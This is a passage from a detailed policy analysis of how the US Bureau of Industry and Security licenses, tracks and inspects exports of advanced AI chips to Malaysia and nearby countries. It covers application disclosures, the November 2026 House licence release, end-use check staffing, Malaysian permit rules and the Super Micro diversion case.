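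Case-by-case review gives officials the most discretion. *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a law-firm analysis in Legal 500, interprets the phrase to mean that BIS will be open to issuing licences. This is reasonable, since BIS could have chosen a presumption of denial, but case-by-case review does not commit BIS to any approval rate.

The officer gets more specific guidance for some exports than for others. For H200-class chips going to China, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register provides something close to a checklist. Among other things, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its remote users. The general test for regional-stability controls is much vaguer. Under the June 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, officials ask whether an export could add to a country's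 military capabilities in a way that upsets the region's military balance. That test makes sense for missiles but is hard to apply to ten racks in a commercial data centre.

For data centres with Chinese tenants, BIS has announced case-by-case review without saying what it will consider. Because of how this policy meets the older control, an operator may face a stricter review when its Chinese tenant has access to less computing power. If a Chinese company rents 4,000 of the 10,000 B200s at one site, it has access to 144 million TPP, twelve times the limit, and the operator gets case-by-case review. If the company instead rents 300 of the 500 B200s at a smaller site, it has access to 10.8 million TPP, which is below the limit. But it is now the main user, so BIS treats the chips as "for" a Chinese company, and the operator presumably faces a presumption of denial.

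### The factors for the five countries

According to National Law Review, BIS has named three factors it considers in licence applications for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. BIS has not said how it weighs them.

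Of the three factors, only the effect on US security depends much on the particular sale. The other two concern the country, so they should come out the same for every Malaysian application in a given month. An operator in Johor cannot improve its result on them by being careful, and it benefits from whatever its government does well even if it is careless. These two factors make more sense as a way to put pressure on governments than to tell good buyers from bad ones.

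Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export US-made high-performance AI chips or move them through the country, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance (MITI, 2025). But this rule was already in force when the Gigabyte rack went from Malaysia to Shanghai. One rack is weak evidence of how well the system works overall, though a licensing officer would want to know whether anyone applied for a permit and, if not, what Malaysia did about it. The rule also does not cover chips that stay in Johor and serve Chinese users over a network.

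Singapore's case depends partly on cooperation. In a joint statement quoted in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two ministries said they were talking to US authorities about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. They also said they did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. For the enforcement factor, BIS would presumably care more about whether Singapore shares company records and helps with investigations than about these statements.

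### Which steps need scarce skills

Much of the work is clerical. Staff register the application, check that no documents are missing, send it to the departments, track the deadlines and issue the letters. Software could do a good part of this. Classifying the ten racks is also easy, because Nvidia's products are well known and an officer can look up their TPP. BIS needs a chip engineer when the design is new or custom-made, or when a manufacturer argues that a chip falls outside the controls.

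Finding out who owns or controls the buyer is harder. Holland & Knight point out that control counts as well as ownership. A company registry may list the shareholders of a Singapore tenant but may not show that a Chinese company controls the tenant through a loan or contract. An officer may need to read Chinese, Malay, Thai or Portuguese records and know how companies hide their owners. Intelligence reports can help, but only staff with security clearances can read them.

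The data-centre test is also hard to apply. Deciding whether two sites are "linked" requires an understanding of how their networks share work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power that separate Chinese customers use. If two unrelated Chinese tenants rent 200 B200s each, each has 7.2 million TPP and together they have 14.4 million, so whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether their totals are combined.

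BIS can reuse some of this work across applications. It can assess Malaysia's export controls once and update the assessment when something changes, and it needs to classify a GB300 rack only once. It can reuse research on a buyer until the buyer's owners or customers change, which may happen soon if the buyer rents out computing power.

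## What applications reveal about end use, and what they miss

The officer reviewing the application for the ten racks bound for Johor starts with the Taiwanese exporter's description of them. A year ago, BIS would have received no application because the same sale needed no licence. But the exporter sells to a cloud company whose customers will use the chips, and the officer may not know who those customers are even if the application is complete and truthful.

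### What an exporter discloses

An exporter applying for a licence has to identify the goods and give their classification, quantity and value. It must also name the purchaser, any intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user, describe the end use, and attach supporting documents such as technical specifications. In its January 2026 rule, BIS estimated that the standard application takes 29.7 minutes, which is enough time to copy out the details of an order but not to find out who owns the buyer.

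When Nvidia applied to sell chips to Chinese companies in 2026, it often listed other firms that might install the servers, as Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. Nvidia and AMD also rated the risk of diversion for each sale.

The Johor company could name itself as the end user and give "cloud services" as the end use, and the officer would learn nothing about its tenants. The officer can ask for more, but the quality of the operator's customer checks limits what the officer can learn. Since November the exporter should already have details of those checks, because it needs them for the data-centre test.

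### What officials know when no licence is needed

When sales to Singapore and its neighbours needed no licence, suppliers held the records and BIS had to know which ones to ask for. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that the US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, and that in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. If those sales had needed licences, BIS would have had a file on each one before delivery.

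US customs data probably would not fill this gap. American exporters file shipment details through the Automated Export System, which is designed for goods leaving the United States. The system presumably has no record of racks that go directly from a factory in Taiwan to Johor. Taiwanese and Malaysian customs should have records, but BIS would need those governments' help to see them. Even then, BIS would normally learn which company received the racks, but not which tenants use them.

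The US government dealt with this problem differently for H200s going to China. Dhar reports that President Trump required these chips, which are assembled in Taiwan, to pass through the United States on the way, where the government could collect a 25% tariff and carry out a security check. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a legal analysis, also predicts that the tariff will apply when the chips arrive for laboratory testing. The detour also gives US officials a customs record. For racks that go straight from Taiwan to Johor, the licence application may be the only document the US government receives before delivery.

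### The most demanding application

BIS asks for far more than the standard details when an exporter wants case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China or Macau. Its January 2026 rule contains nine certifications, several of which concern who will use the chips:

- **Forbidden users.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no blacklisted or military party will get remote access.
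- **Customer screening.** It obtains a description of the recipient's "Know Your Customer" procedures and gives it to BIS.
- **Remote users.** It lists the intended remote users who are in China or seven other places (Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.
- **Trained models.** If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter verifies that the recipient will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it elsewhere.
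- **Physical security.** It describes how the recipient protects the site.

Most of the other certifications protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay their orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips for them. Under the volume cap, which BIS measures in TPP, exports of a product to China and Macau may total no more than half of what American users have received since it went on sale. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to users in the United States, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China. BIS can compare these figures with a manufacturer's sales records, but they do not show how buyers will use the chips.

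An independent laboratory must also confirm the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial interest in the sale, and it may test a sample of its own choosing. These tests would catch a manufacturer that shipped a more powerful chip under an old name, but they would not reveal a buyer's plan to rent the chips to a military laboratory.

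The table compares what officials learn before delivery in three situations.

| Information | No licence, shipped from Taiwan | Standard application | H200-class chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Only if officials ask the companies | Yes | Yes, with laboratory tests |
| Buyer and recipient | Only if officials ask | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient's customer checks | Only if officials ask | If officials ask or the exporter attaches them | Yes |
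| Remote users | Only if officials ask | If the exporter names them or officials ask | Those linked to the eight listed places |

Even the January requirements have gaps. BIS allows case-by-case review if the exporter commits to supply the certification before export, so officials could in principle approve a sale before seeing some of the evidence. The list of remote users would also omit a Singapore start-up with no parent in a listed place, even if it trains models for a client in Shenzhen.

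The future buyers had some influence over these conditions. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the proposed US terms through Nvidia in early 2026, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), which cites a Reuters report on a congressional committee's findings. Regulators often consult industry, and buyers can point out requirements they could not meet. But these two companies also had an interest in keeping questions about their own customers narrow.

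The January requirements do not apply to the ten racks for Johor, but officials could still ask the exporter many of the same questions.

### Who can see licence records

The public normally cannot see licence applications, because the Export Control Reform Act keeps them confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee can publish them if it decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest", as Goel explains in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The committee used this power in November 2026, after BIS gave Congress details of approved and rejected applications.

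Congress also passed a law in 2025 requiring BIS to send two committees a report every year. Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* explains that the report must include the end user's location, the estimated value of each sale and BIS's decision, as well as the date, location and result of each end-use check. The first report was due by 19 August 2026. Only the aggregate statistics are public, and the statute on govinfo requires BIS to leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation. Congress could already request all this information, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out, but BIS must now send it without a request.

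The annual report will be of little use for tracking chips in Southeast Asia. According to the bill text in the Congressional Record (2025), it covers only companies that are both in an arms-embargoed country and on the Entity List or BIS's separate list of military end users. An ordinary cloud company in Johor meets neither condition. Megaspeed is now blacklisted, but it is in Singapore, so the report would also leave out an application to supply it there. A congressional committee that wants to know who is buying chips in Malaysia still has to ask BIS.

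This secrecy protects prices, customers' identities and sometimes technical details that competitors would like to have. BIS has also argued that published extracts mislead people. When the same House committee released licensing data on Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2021, BIS called it "an arbitrary snapshot in time" that risked politicising its decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. But outsiders cannot point out a suspicious buyer if they don't know that anyone has applied to supply it.

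### What the House committee released

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published information on applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that applicants requested 3.4 million chips and that more than 879,000 were approved. It calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The approvals covered 21 applications, according to *Brian Mast, Çin'e 879 binden fazla Nvidia ve AMD çip ihracatı onayını*, a report on the Turkish news site Haberler. They date from December 2025 to 11 May 2026.

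BIS approved every chip requested for Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 requested for Alibaba, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. These four companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing". It looks less so given that only Tencent, with 17% of the approved chips, was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. But officials had some warning about the other three, because the Pentagon had briefly listed them in February before withdrawing the list.

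Far fewer chips also reached China than the approvals covered. In February the head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The committee's records mark the approved orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). In July Under Secretary Kessler said that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). The Chinese government had approved few purchases.

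Sales then picked up for a while. Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October. The news site Forkast, citing Reuters, gives a price of roughly $27,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia would have sold about 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved for Nvidia and AMD together. In November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped all H200 shipments to China.

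A gap between licensed and actual exports is normal. After the 2021 release, the Commerce Department said that exporters use only about half of all licences, according to *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, a Reuters story reposted by Up News Info. Licences generally last four years, so an exporter can obtain one long before it has a firm order. The first year of Malaysian licences will therefore be a poor guide to how many chips Malaysia has received, unless BIS also collects delivery figures.

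The number of refusals is harder to determine. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that BIS rejected most of the chips requested, but the totals show only that it had not approved about 2.56 million of them by 11 May. Some of the applications for those chips may have been pending or returned without action. The 2021 figures raise the same problem. BIS approved 69% of the requests to supply Huawei in that period, but Representative Michael McCaul, describing what appear to be the same data, said that it had declined less than 1% of licences, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* (2023). Both figures can be right only if BIS had returned most of the other applications or had not yet decided them.

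HeadTopics also reports that BIS rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If so, licensing worked as intended in this case, since officials saw who wanted the chips and could stop the sale. But the users were easy to identify because the two companies applied in their own names. A Chinese company that expects a refusal has good reason to let someone else apply.

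### Do exporters know who will use the chips?

Licensing makes end use visible only if the exporter knows who will use the chips and tells BIS the truth, officials can check that information, and it remains true after delivery.

BIS has doubted how much exporters know about who ends up with their products. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal found that China's nuclear weapons institute had bought Intel and Nvidia chips from resellers, even though it had been on a US blacklist since 1997. BIS responded that mass-market products pass through many hands and that "full visibility on ultimate end users is a large undertaking", ExecutiveGov reports.

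AI servers should be easier to track than mass-market chips. A GB300 rack is large, expensive and sold to relatively few customers, and Gigabyte matched the serial numbers of the rack found in Shanghai to its Malaysian buyer. A server maker that sells directly to a data-centre operator should know who will own the machines, but one that sells through a distributor has to ask.

Remote users are harder to identify. The operator knows who pays for its computing power, but that customer may be reselling it. An operator may also order chips before it has signed up any customers, and then even an honest operator can only describe the customers it hopes to attract.

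Still, a licence requirement can produce information that the exporter would not otherwise have. Without one, a server maker has a commercial reason not to question a good customer too closely. If BIS will not approve a sale until it knows who the tenants are, the exporter has to ask and the operator has to answer to get its chips. This is probably the best argument for licensing as a source of information, and it is strongest when chips are scarce and the operator cannot easily buy elsewhere.

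### Do they tell BIS the truth?

Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every one of their applications in the House release. They had an obvious interest in doing so, though some of the ratings may have been right. Because the ratings are all the same, they cannot help a licensing officer decide which sales to look at first.

In April 2026, for instance, Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. The New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies traced the company to relatives of Megaspeed's former chief executive, according to RedState. Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Megaspeed ten months before the application, says it never shipped an H200 to New Century Lettall and will not do so. The application gave officials the buyer's name, but the low rating gave them no reason to look into its owners.

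Defenders of licensing can reply that even a false application is useful. A licence obtained by lying is void from the start, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. An application also gives prosecutors a signed statement to compare with the supplier's emails and sales records from the same week, whereas without one they may have to prove that the supplier knew where its chips would end up.

The threat is strongest against companies with a lot to lose in the United States, such as Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro, and probably makes them more careful about what they sign. It is weaker against a small buyer in Johor, which may have no American assets and whose managers may be hard to extradite. The buyer may also have lied to the exporter, who then repeats the lie in good faith, so that the only fraud was committed by someone abroad.

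### Can officials check?

In its January rule, BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. Some are easy to confirm, because the laboratory tests the hardware and the manufacturer's accounts show how many chips it has sold in the United States. To confirm a list of remote users, BIS would need the operator's contracts or usage records, and it might still miss a customer acting for someone else.

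The installers named in Nvidia's applications should have been easier to check. New York Times reporters visited the offices of two, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, and found both empty. Nobody there had heard of the companies, and there was little about them online, according to Dhar. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists such warning signs, including customers with almost no online presence. Yet Forkast, citing Reuters, reports that by July 2026 the US had cleared Maginfra to receive H200s itself.

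Officials may have known about the empty offices and had reasons to approve the sales anyway. The Commerce Department says several agencies deliberate over each decision, but their reasoning is not public. Either way, a lack of information was not the main problem, since the applications named the companies and reporters could discover that something was wrong without a security clearance. Naming a buyer in an application helps only if someone has the time and inclination to investigate.

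Checking the ten racks could be harder because the officer would be dealing with companies in Malaysia and perhaps tenants in several other countries. A pre-licence check can confirm that the Johor company has a building with enough power and cooling for the racks, but it is less likely to reveal who will log in to them.

### Do the answers stay true?

An application describes a plan that may change soon after delivery. The operator can sell the racks, or keep them and replace a Malaysian tenant with a Chinese one. The buyer may also change hands. RedState reports, for example, that a supplier to the Chinese military acquired 90% of Century Litong, the owner of New Century Lettall, in late 2023 and the rest by 2024. A description of New Century Lettall's ownership that was correct in early 2023 would have been out of date a year later.

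The data-centre test covers changes of tenant, but BIS learns of a change only if the operator applies for a new licence or somebody else reports it. Operators with the most to hide are the least likely to apply. A licence condition requiring operators to report new tenants would keep the licensing officer informed after delivery, but it too would depend largely on what operators chose to report.

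Some of the information in an application stays accurate longer. The racks' specifications do not change, and the application remains a record of who took delivery and what they promised. If a rack from Johor turned up in Shanghai two years later, investigators could start with the recipient named in the application.

### Patterns across applications

Officials can learn things from a set of applications that they could not learn from any one of them. According to the Haberler report, all but two of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix, ZTE Kangxun Telecom, and Lenovo and its affiliates among the possible installers. Several AMD applications listed some of the firms from Nvidia's applications as the final recipients. An officer who read all the applications would have seen that two unfamiliar contractors with empty offices might handle equipment for a large share of Nvidia's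 Chinese customers.

BIS could look for similar patterns in Southeast Asia. Three buyers with different names might share a director or an address. Several exporters might apply to ship racks to the same building in Johor, and together the racks might need more electricity than the building has. An operator might tell Dell that its tenants are Malaysian banks and tell Supermicro that they are game studios. No exporter could notice this alone, because each sees only its own sales.

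This is an advantage over leaving the checks to companies, but only if the data are complete and someone analyses them. Officials would have to match company names across languages and compare new applications with old ones, which is different work from deciding one case within 90 days. They would also see only part of the market. A buyer could avoid the comparison by ordering through a company in a country that is not on BIS's list, such as the Philippines or Germany.

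## Checks after the chips are delivered

If BIS approves the ten racks for Johor, it can set conditions on their use, ask for reports, inspect the data centre and revoke the licence. How much it learns this way depends mostly on how many inspectors it has abroad and how far the Malaysian government cooperates.

### What a licence lets BIS demand

A licence condition makes a promise legally binding. BIS could require the Johor company to keep the racks in a named building, confirm their serial numbers on arrival, report each new tenant and let American officials in. The January 2026 terms for H200-class chips going to China, which include customer screening, give some idea of what BIS considers reasonable.

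Delivery reports would be especially useful because exporters use only about half of all licences, so BIS can't tell from an approval for ten racks how many reached Johor. BIS will get monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centres in the five countries, but for licensed shipments it presumably has to make reporting a condition of each licence. Otherwise it could have better delivery figures for American operators than for the local ones it worries about.

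Revoking a licence stops future shipments, which matters when a buyer takes delivery in batches over several years, but it does little about chips that have already arrived. For chips already in Johor, BIS has to rely on the operator's wish to buy more and on the threat of penalties. The maximum financial penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), BIS's head of export enforcement, told Congress that this is too low to deter violators.

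According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, its officials may check any item subject to the EAR, even one that needed no licence. They could therefore have asked to visit Malaysian data centres before November. If the chips were exported under a licence, though, an inspector can compare what the exporter said about them with what is in the building.

### How an end-use check works

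An end-use check is a visit to a foreign company to find out whether it is a reliable recipient of US-controlled goods and is using them as the rules and any licence conditions require. BIS makes pre-licence checks, which can pause an application, and post-shipment verifications, which take place after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes the process.

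A check begins when BIS analysts called export compliance specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. When racks go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, a specialist may notice the Johor company only because of the licence file. Once a supervisor approves the check, the specialist asks the exporter for documents such as the licence, the invoice and the bill of lading.

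BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspector arranges the visit through the US embassy, so the operator will usually know that an inspection is coming. Most inspectors are export control officers, whom BIS posts to embassies and consulates. Elsewhere it sends special agents from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sentinel Program* (2015) describes these trips as a scheme for checking foreign companies and meeting their governments.

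After the visit, the inspector writes a report and recommends one of three ratings:

- **Favourable** means that the company is using the goods in full compliance with the licence and the rules.
- **Unfavourable** means that there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user.
- **Unverified** means that the inspector could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or could not be found.

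A supervisor makes the final decision. After an unfavourable rating, the specialist should open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, which flags it for closer screening when it next appears in a licence application. After an unverified rating, the company also goes on the watch list, and BIS may add it to the public Unverified List.

### What the host government must allow

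US officials may enter a data centre in Johor only if the operator and the Malaysian government both agree.

When a check is refused, BIS makes trade harder for the company. Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* explains that exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a company on the Unverified List and need a special statement for each shipment. If the company's government is still blocking the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose access to US technology because of its government's decision. This is hard on the company, but it gives a government that wants data centres a good reason to admit inspectors.

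Under a 2024 BIS scheme, a data centre could apply for approval to receive chips without individual licences. Agencies would consider whether the data centre agreed to on-site checks by US officials, and its government had to give assurances about the secure use of the technology, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026 along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, so an operator in Johor can no longer volunteer for inspections in return for easier imports.

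### What an inspector can see

An inspector can count the ten racks, compare their serial numbers with the exporter's records and see whether the racks are running. A visit is therefore a good way to find out whether chips have disappeared. For example, an officer who visited Gigabyte's Malaysian customer after its rack had left for Shanghai would have had a fair chance of noticing that it was missing.

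Rented computing power is much harder to inspect because an inspector can't tell who is using the chips by looking at them. Suppose an operator has 2,000 B200s and says that a Chinese tenant rents 300 of them, just under the limit in the data-centre test. To confirm that figure, the inspector would need the tenant's contract and the system logs showing which customer's work ran on which chips. He would also need the skill to read the logs and some reason to trust them. The operator could rent the tenant another 100 chips the next day without changing any hardware. If the tenant also used a linked data centre in Batam, the inspector would need the records of both sites for the same period.

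Even complete records at the data centre might not show that a tenant was training models for somebody else. The inspector would need the tenant's own files to find that out.

BIS's ratings suit physical goods better than rented computing capacity. If an officer finds every rack but cannot confirm who uses them, a "favourable" rating would overstate what the officer confirmed, while an "unverified" rating could penalise an honest operator. BIS could partly address this through licence conditions, for instance by requiring operators to keep usage logs for several years and show them on request. An inspector could then examine how the chips were used in the months before the visit as well as on the day.

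### How many officers and how many checks

BIS has roughly doubled its presence abroad since 2025, from a very low base. The figures come from several documents:

| Period | Officers abroad | End-use checks worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 and 2023 | 11, plus one analyst | 2,988 over the two years |
| Fiscal 2024 | No figure | More than 1,400, in 60 countries |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12 (June 2025) | 1,840, in 73 countries |
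| Fiscal 2026 | 25 (July 2026) | No figure |

The first row is from the watchdog's May audit and BIS's reply to it. The 2024 figure is from the findings of a House bill on Congress.wiki and counts checks by export control officers. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives the figure of 12 officers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives the number of checks in 2025. The latest staffing figure is from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), which refers to "enforcement officials" overseas, probably meaning export control officers.

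Of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, 54 were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited the buyer before deciding for roughly one application in 560. The Johor company is unlikely to see an inspector before its racks arrive unless BIS treats AI chips very differently from other goods.

Export control officers carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks. If 12 officers worked all year, they averaged about 135 checks each, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts.

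These are worldwide totals, and neither Kessler nor the annual report gives the number of officers covering Southeast Asia. Malaysia had 55 data centres in operation in November 2026, though some may not hold advanced AI chips. A single officer covering Malaysia would have up to 55 sites to check, or up to 117 if companies build all the approved projects. At 135 checks a year, that officer could visit each of the 55 twice but would have little time for other exports. If BIS gave the region five of its 25 officers, each would have 11 Malaysian sites plus a share of those in Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

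Checking chips after delivery looks more manageable if BIS is mainly worried about large Chinese tenants. Three Johor data centres hold most of the computing power that researchers have linked to such tenants overseas, and one officer could visit all three every month. Small buyers would be much harder to track, because they may take delivery of a few racks at a warehouse and resell them within weeks.

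### How well BIS follows up

The watchdog examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and found weaknesses at almost every stage of the process. Most of the specialists who chose the checks did not know or use BIS's own targeting guide. One specialist looked for shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists searched millions of records largely by hand. Of the 157 checks the watchdog examined, 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system.

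The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covered 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders. In 13 cases, specialists had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list. This undermines licensing because an officer reviewing such a company's next application might not know that it had failed a check.

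In its defence, BIS pointed out that almost 20% of the Russia-related checks ended with an unfavourable or unverified rating, so the checks do find problems, at least when BIS has reason to be suspicious. BIS also objected to the auditors' complaint that it checks less than 1% of exports, because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction. The objection is fair, and it applies even more to AI servers, because few companies in the five countries buy them in bulk. BIS could inspect a large share of those buyers with a modest number of visits.

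BIS rejected a recommendation to work out how many checks it needs, arguing that a target could lead inspectors to rush. GAO had already found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. Without an estimate of how many visits the new licences will require, it is hard to judge whether 25 officers abroad are too few or whether the 65 BIS wants would be enough.

### Where the new money went

BIS's budget rose by 23% in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). Most of the new money was for hundreds of enforcement posts, not for the unit that writes rules and handles licences, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics.

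Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* gives the 2026 budget as $235 million, so the 2025 budget must have been about $191 million and the increase about $44 million. Peters put enforcement funding at $87 million in fiscal 2025, and Kessler put it at $122 million in 2026. If both officials counted in the same way, enforcement received $35 million of the increase, or about 80%. That left about $9 million of the increase for everything else BIS does, including licensing and tariff investigations.

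BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026, according to the Bloomberg story. That month, Kessler told Congress that enforcement had 299 positions, but he did not say how many people BIS had hired or how many positions were vacant. He also said enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $301 million for enforcement, enough for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. It also requested $11.7 million for 38 more engineers and technical experts on the licensing side, but mainly to support enforcement cases. The plan would give BIS many more people to check on delivered chips but few more to decide which chips to approve. Inspections can also add to the work of licensing officers, who have to take the findings into account.

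### What Southeast Asian governments collect

Malaysia's trade ministry said its July 2025 rule would require a permit for all exports and transit shipments of high-performance American AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*.

The text of Malaysia's rule may be much narrower. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners points out in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that the rule rests on a law against weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, a company must give 30 days' notice only if it knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may be used in connection with such weapons. The firm leaves open whether the ministry will insist on notice in other cases. If the ministry does not, a trader sending the Gigabyte rack to an ordinary commercial data centre in Shanghai may have broken American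 law without breaking this Malaysian rule. Violations carry fines of up to 20 million ringgit for companies and up to ten years in prison for individuals.

In July 2026 Malaysia described the measure to the WTO as "non-automatic" export licensing, which means that officials can refuse a permit.

The permit rule does not cover racks that stay in Johor, but a newer government plan would. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). Import figures would show how many chips an operator says it has received. Power use offers a rough test of that claim, because busy AI servers use a great deal of electricity, but low consumption may mean either that the chips have gone or that the operator has not yet found tenants. Power use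 also does not show who the tenants are.

Singapore controls sensitive goods under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, and Thailand under a 2019 law on trade related to weapons of mass destruction. Both laws can cover unlisted goods suspected of a link to such weapons, but they deal mainly with goods that leave or pass through the country and were not designed to record who rents computing power.

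### Could this information replace a US application?

The table compares what each source could tell BIS about the ten racks, assuming that Malaysia shares its information.

| Question | US licence application | Malaysian exit permit | Planned Malaysian disclosure | End-use check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is buying the racks? | Yes, before shipment | Only if they later leave | Probably, after arrival | Yes, usually after arrival |
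| Did they arrive? | No | No | Yes, if the operator is honest | Yes |
| Are they still there? | No | Only if someone declares their departure | Power use gives a hint | Yes, on the day of the visit |
| Who uses them remotely? | If the exporter says so or officials ask | No | No | Only if the operator's records show it |

Information from Malaysia could not replace a licence application. It would generally reach BIS after the chips had arrived, too late to stop the sale, and it would not cover remote users. BIS would also depend on a government that wants to attract data centres and may not be eager to report problems at them.

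It could be very useful for confirming an application, though. If BIS had licensed ten racks for a building in Johor and the operator disclosed only six, an officer would know which building to visit first. The two governments' records would be most useful together, as in a 2025 case where Singapore knew that servers with Nvidia chips had left for Malaysia and Malaysia could check whether they had arrived. Singapore's home affairs minister said that Malaysia might not have been their final destination. Malaysia's investment minister then said that local investigators had found no evidence that the servers had reached the data centre that had supposedly bought them.

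BIS can seek this kind of help under trade agreements that, according to its annual report, require several countries to align their export controls with American ones and coordinate on enforcement. But Malaysia has to collect the information before it can share it, and at the end of November its trade minister was still asking Nvidia who the Malaysian buyers were. For now, BIS's licence files will probably be a better record of who is buying new AI chips in Malaysia than anything the Malaysian government has.

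## Known diversion cases and whether licensing would have caught them

Chinese companies have reportedly obtained restricted chips outside the licensing system in three ways. Smugglers have moved chips into China through buyers elsewhere in Asia, which has always been illegal without a licence. Chinese groups have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, which BIS says has required a licence since 2023. Chinese developers have also rented chips that stayed abroad, which was usually legal until November 2026. A licence requirement for Southeast Asia would have affected each differently.

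### The Super Micro charges

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert Nvidia-based servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the end user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

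One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy and one of obstructing justice, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The charges against the other two are still allegations. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

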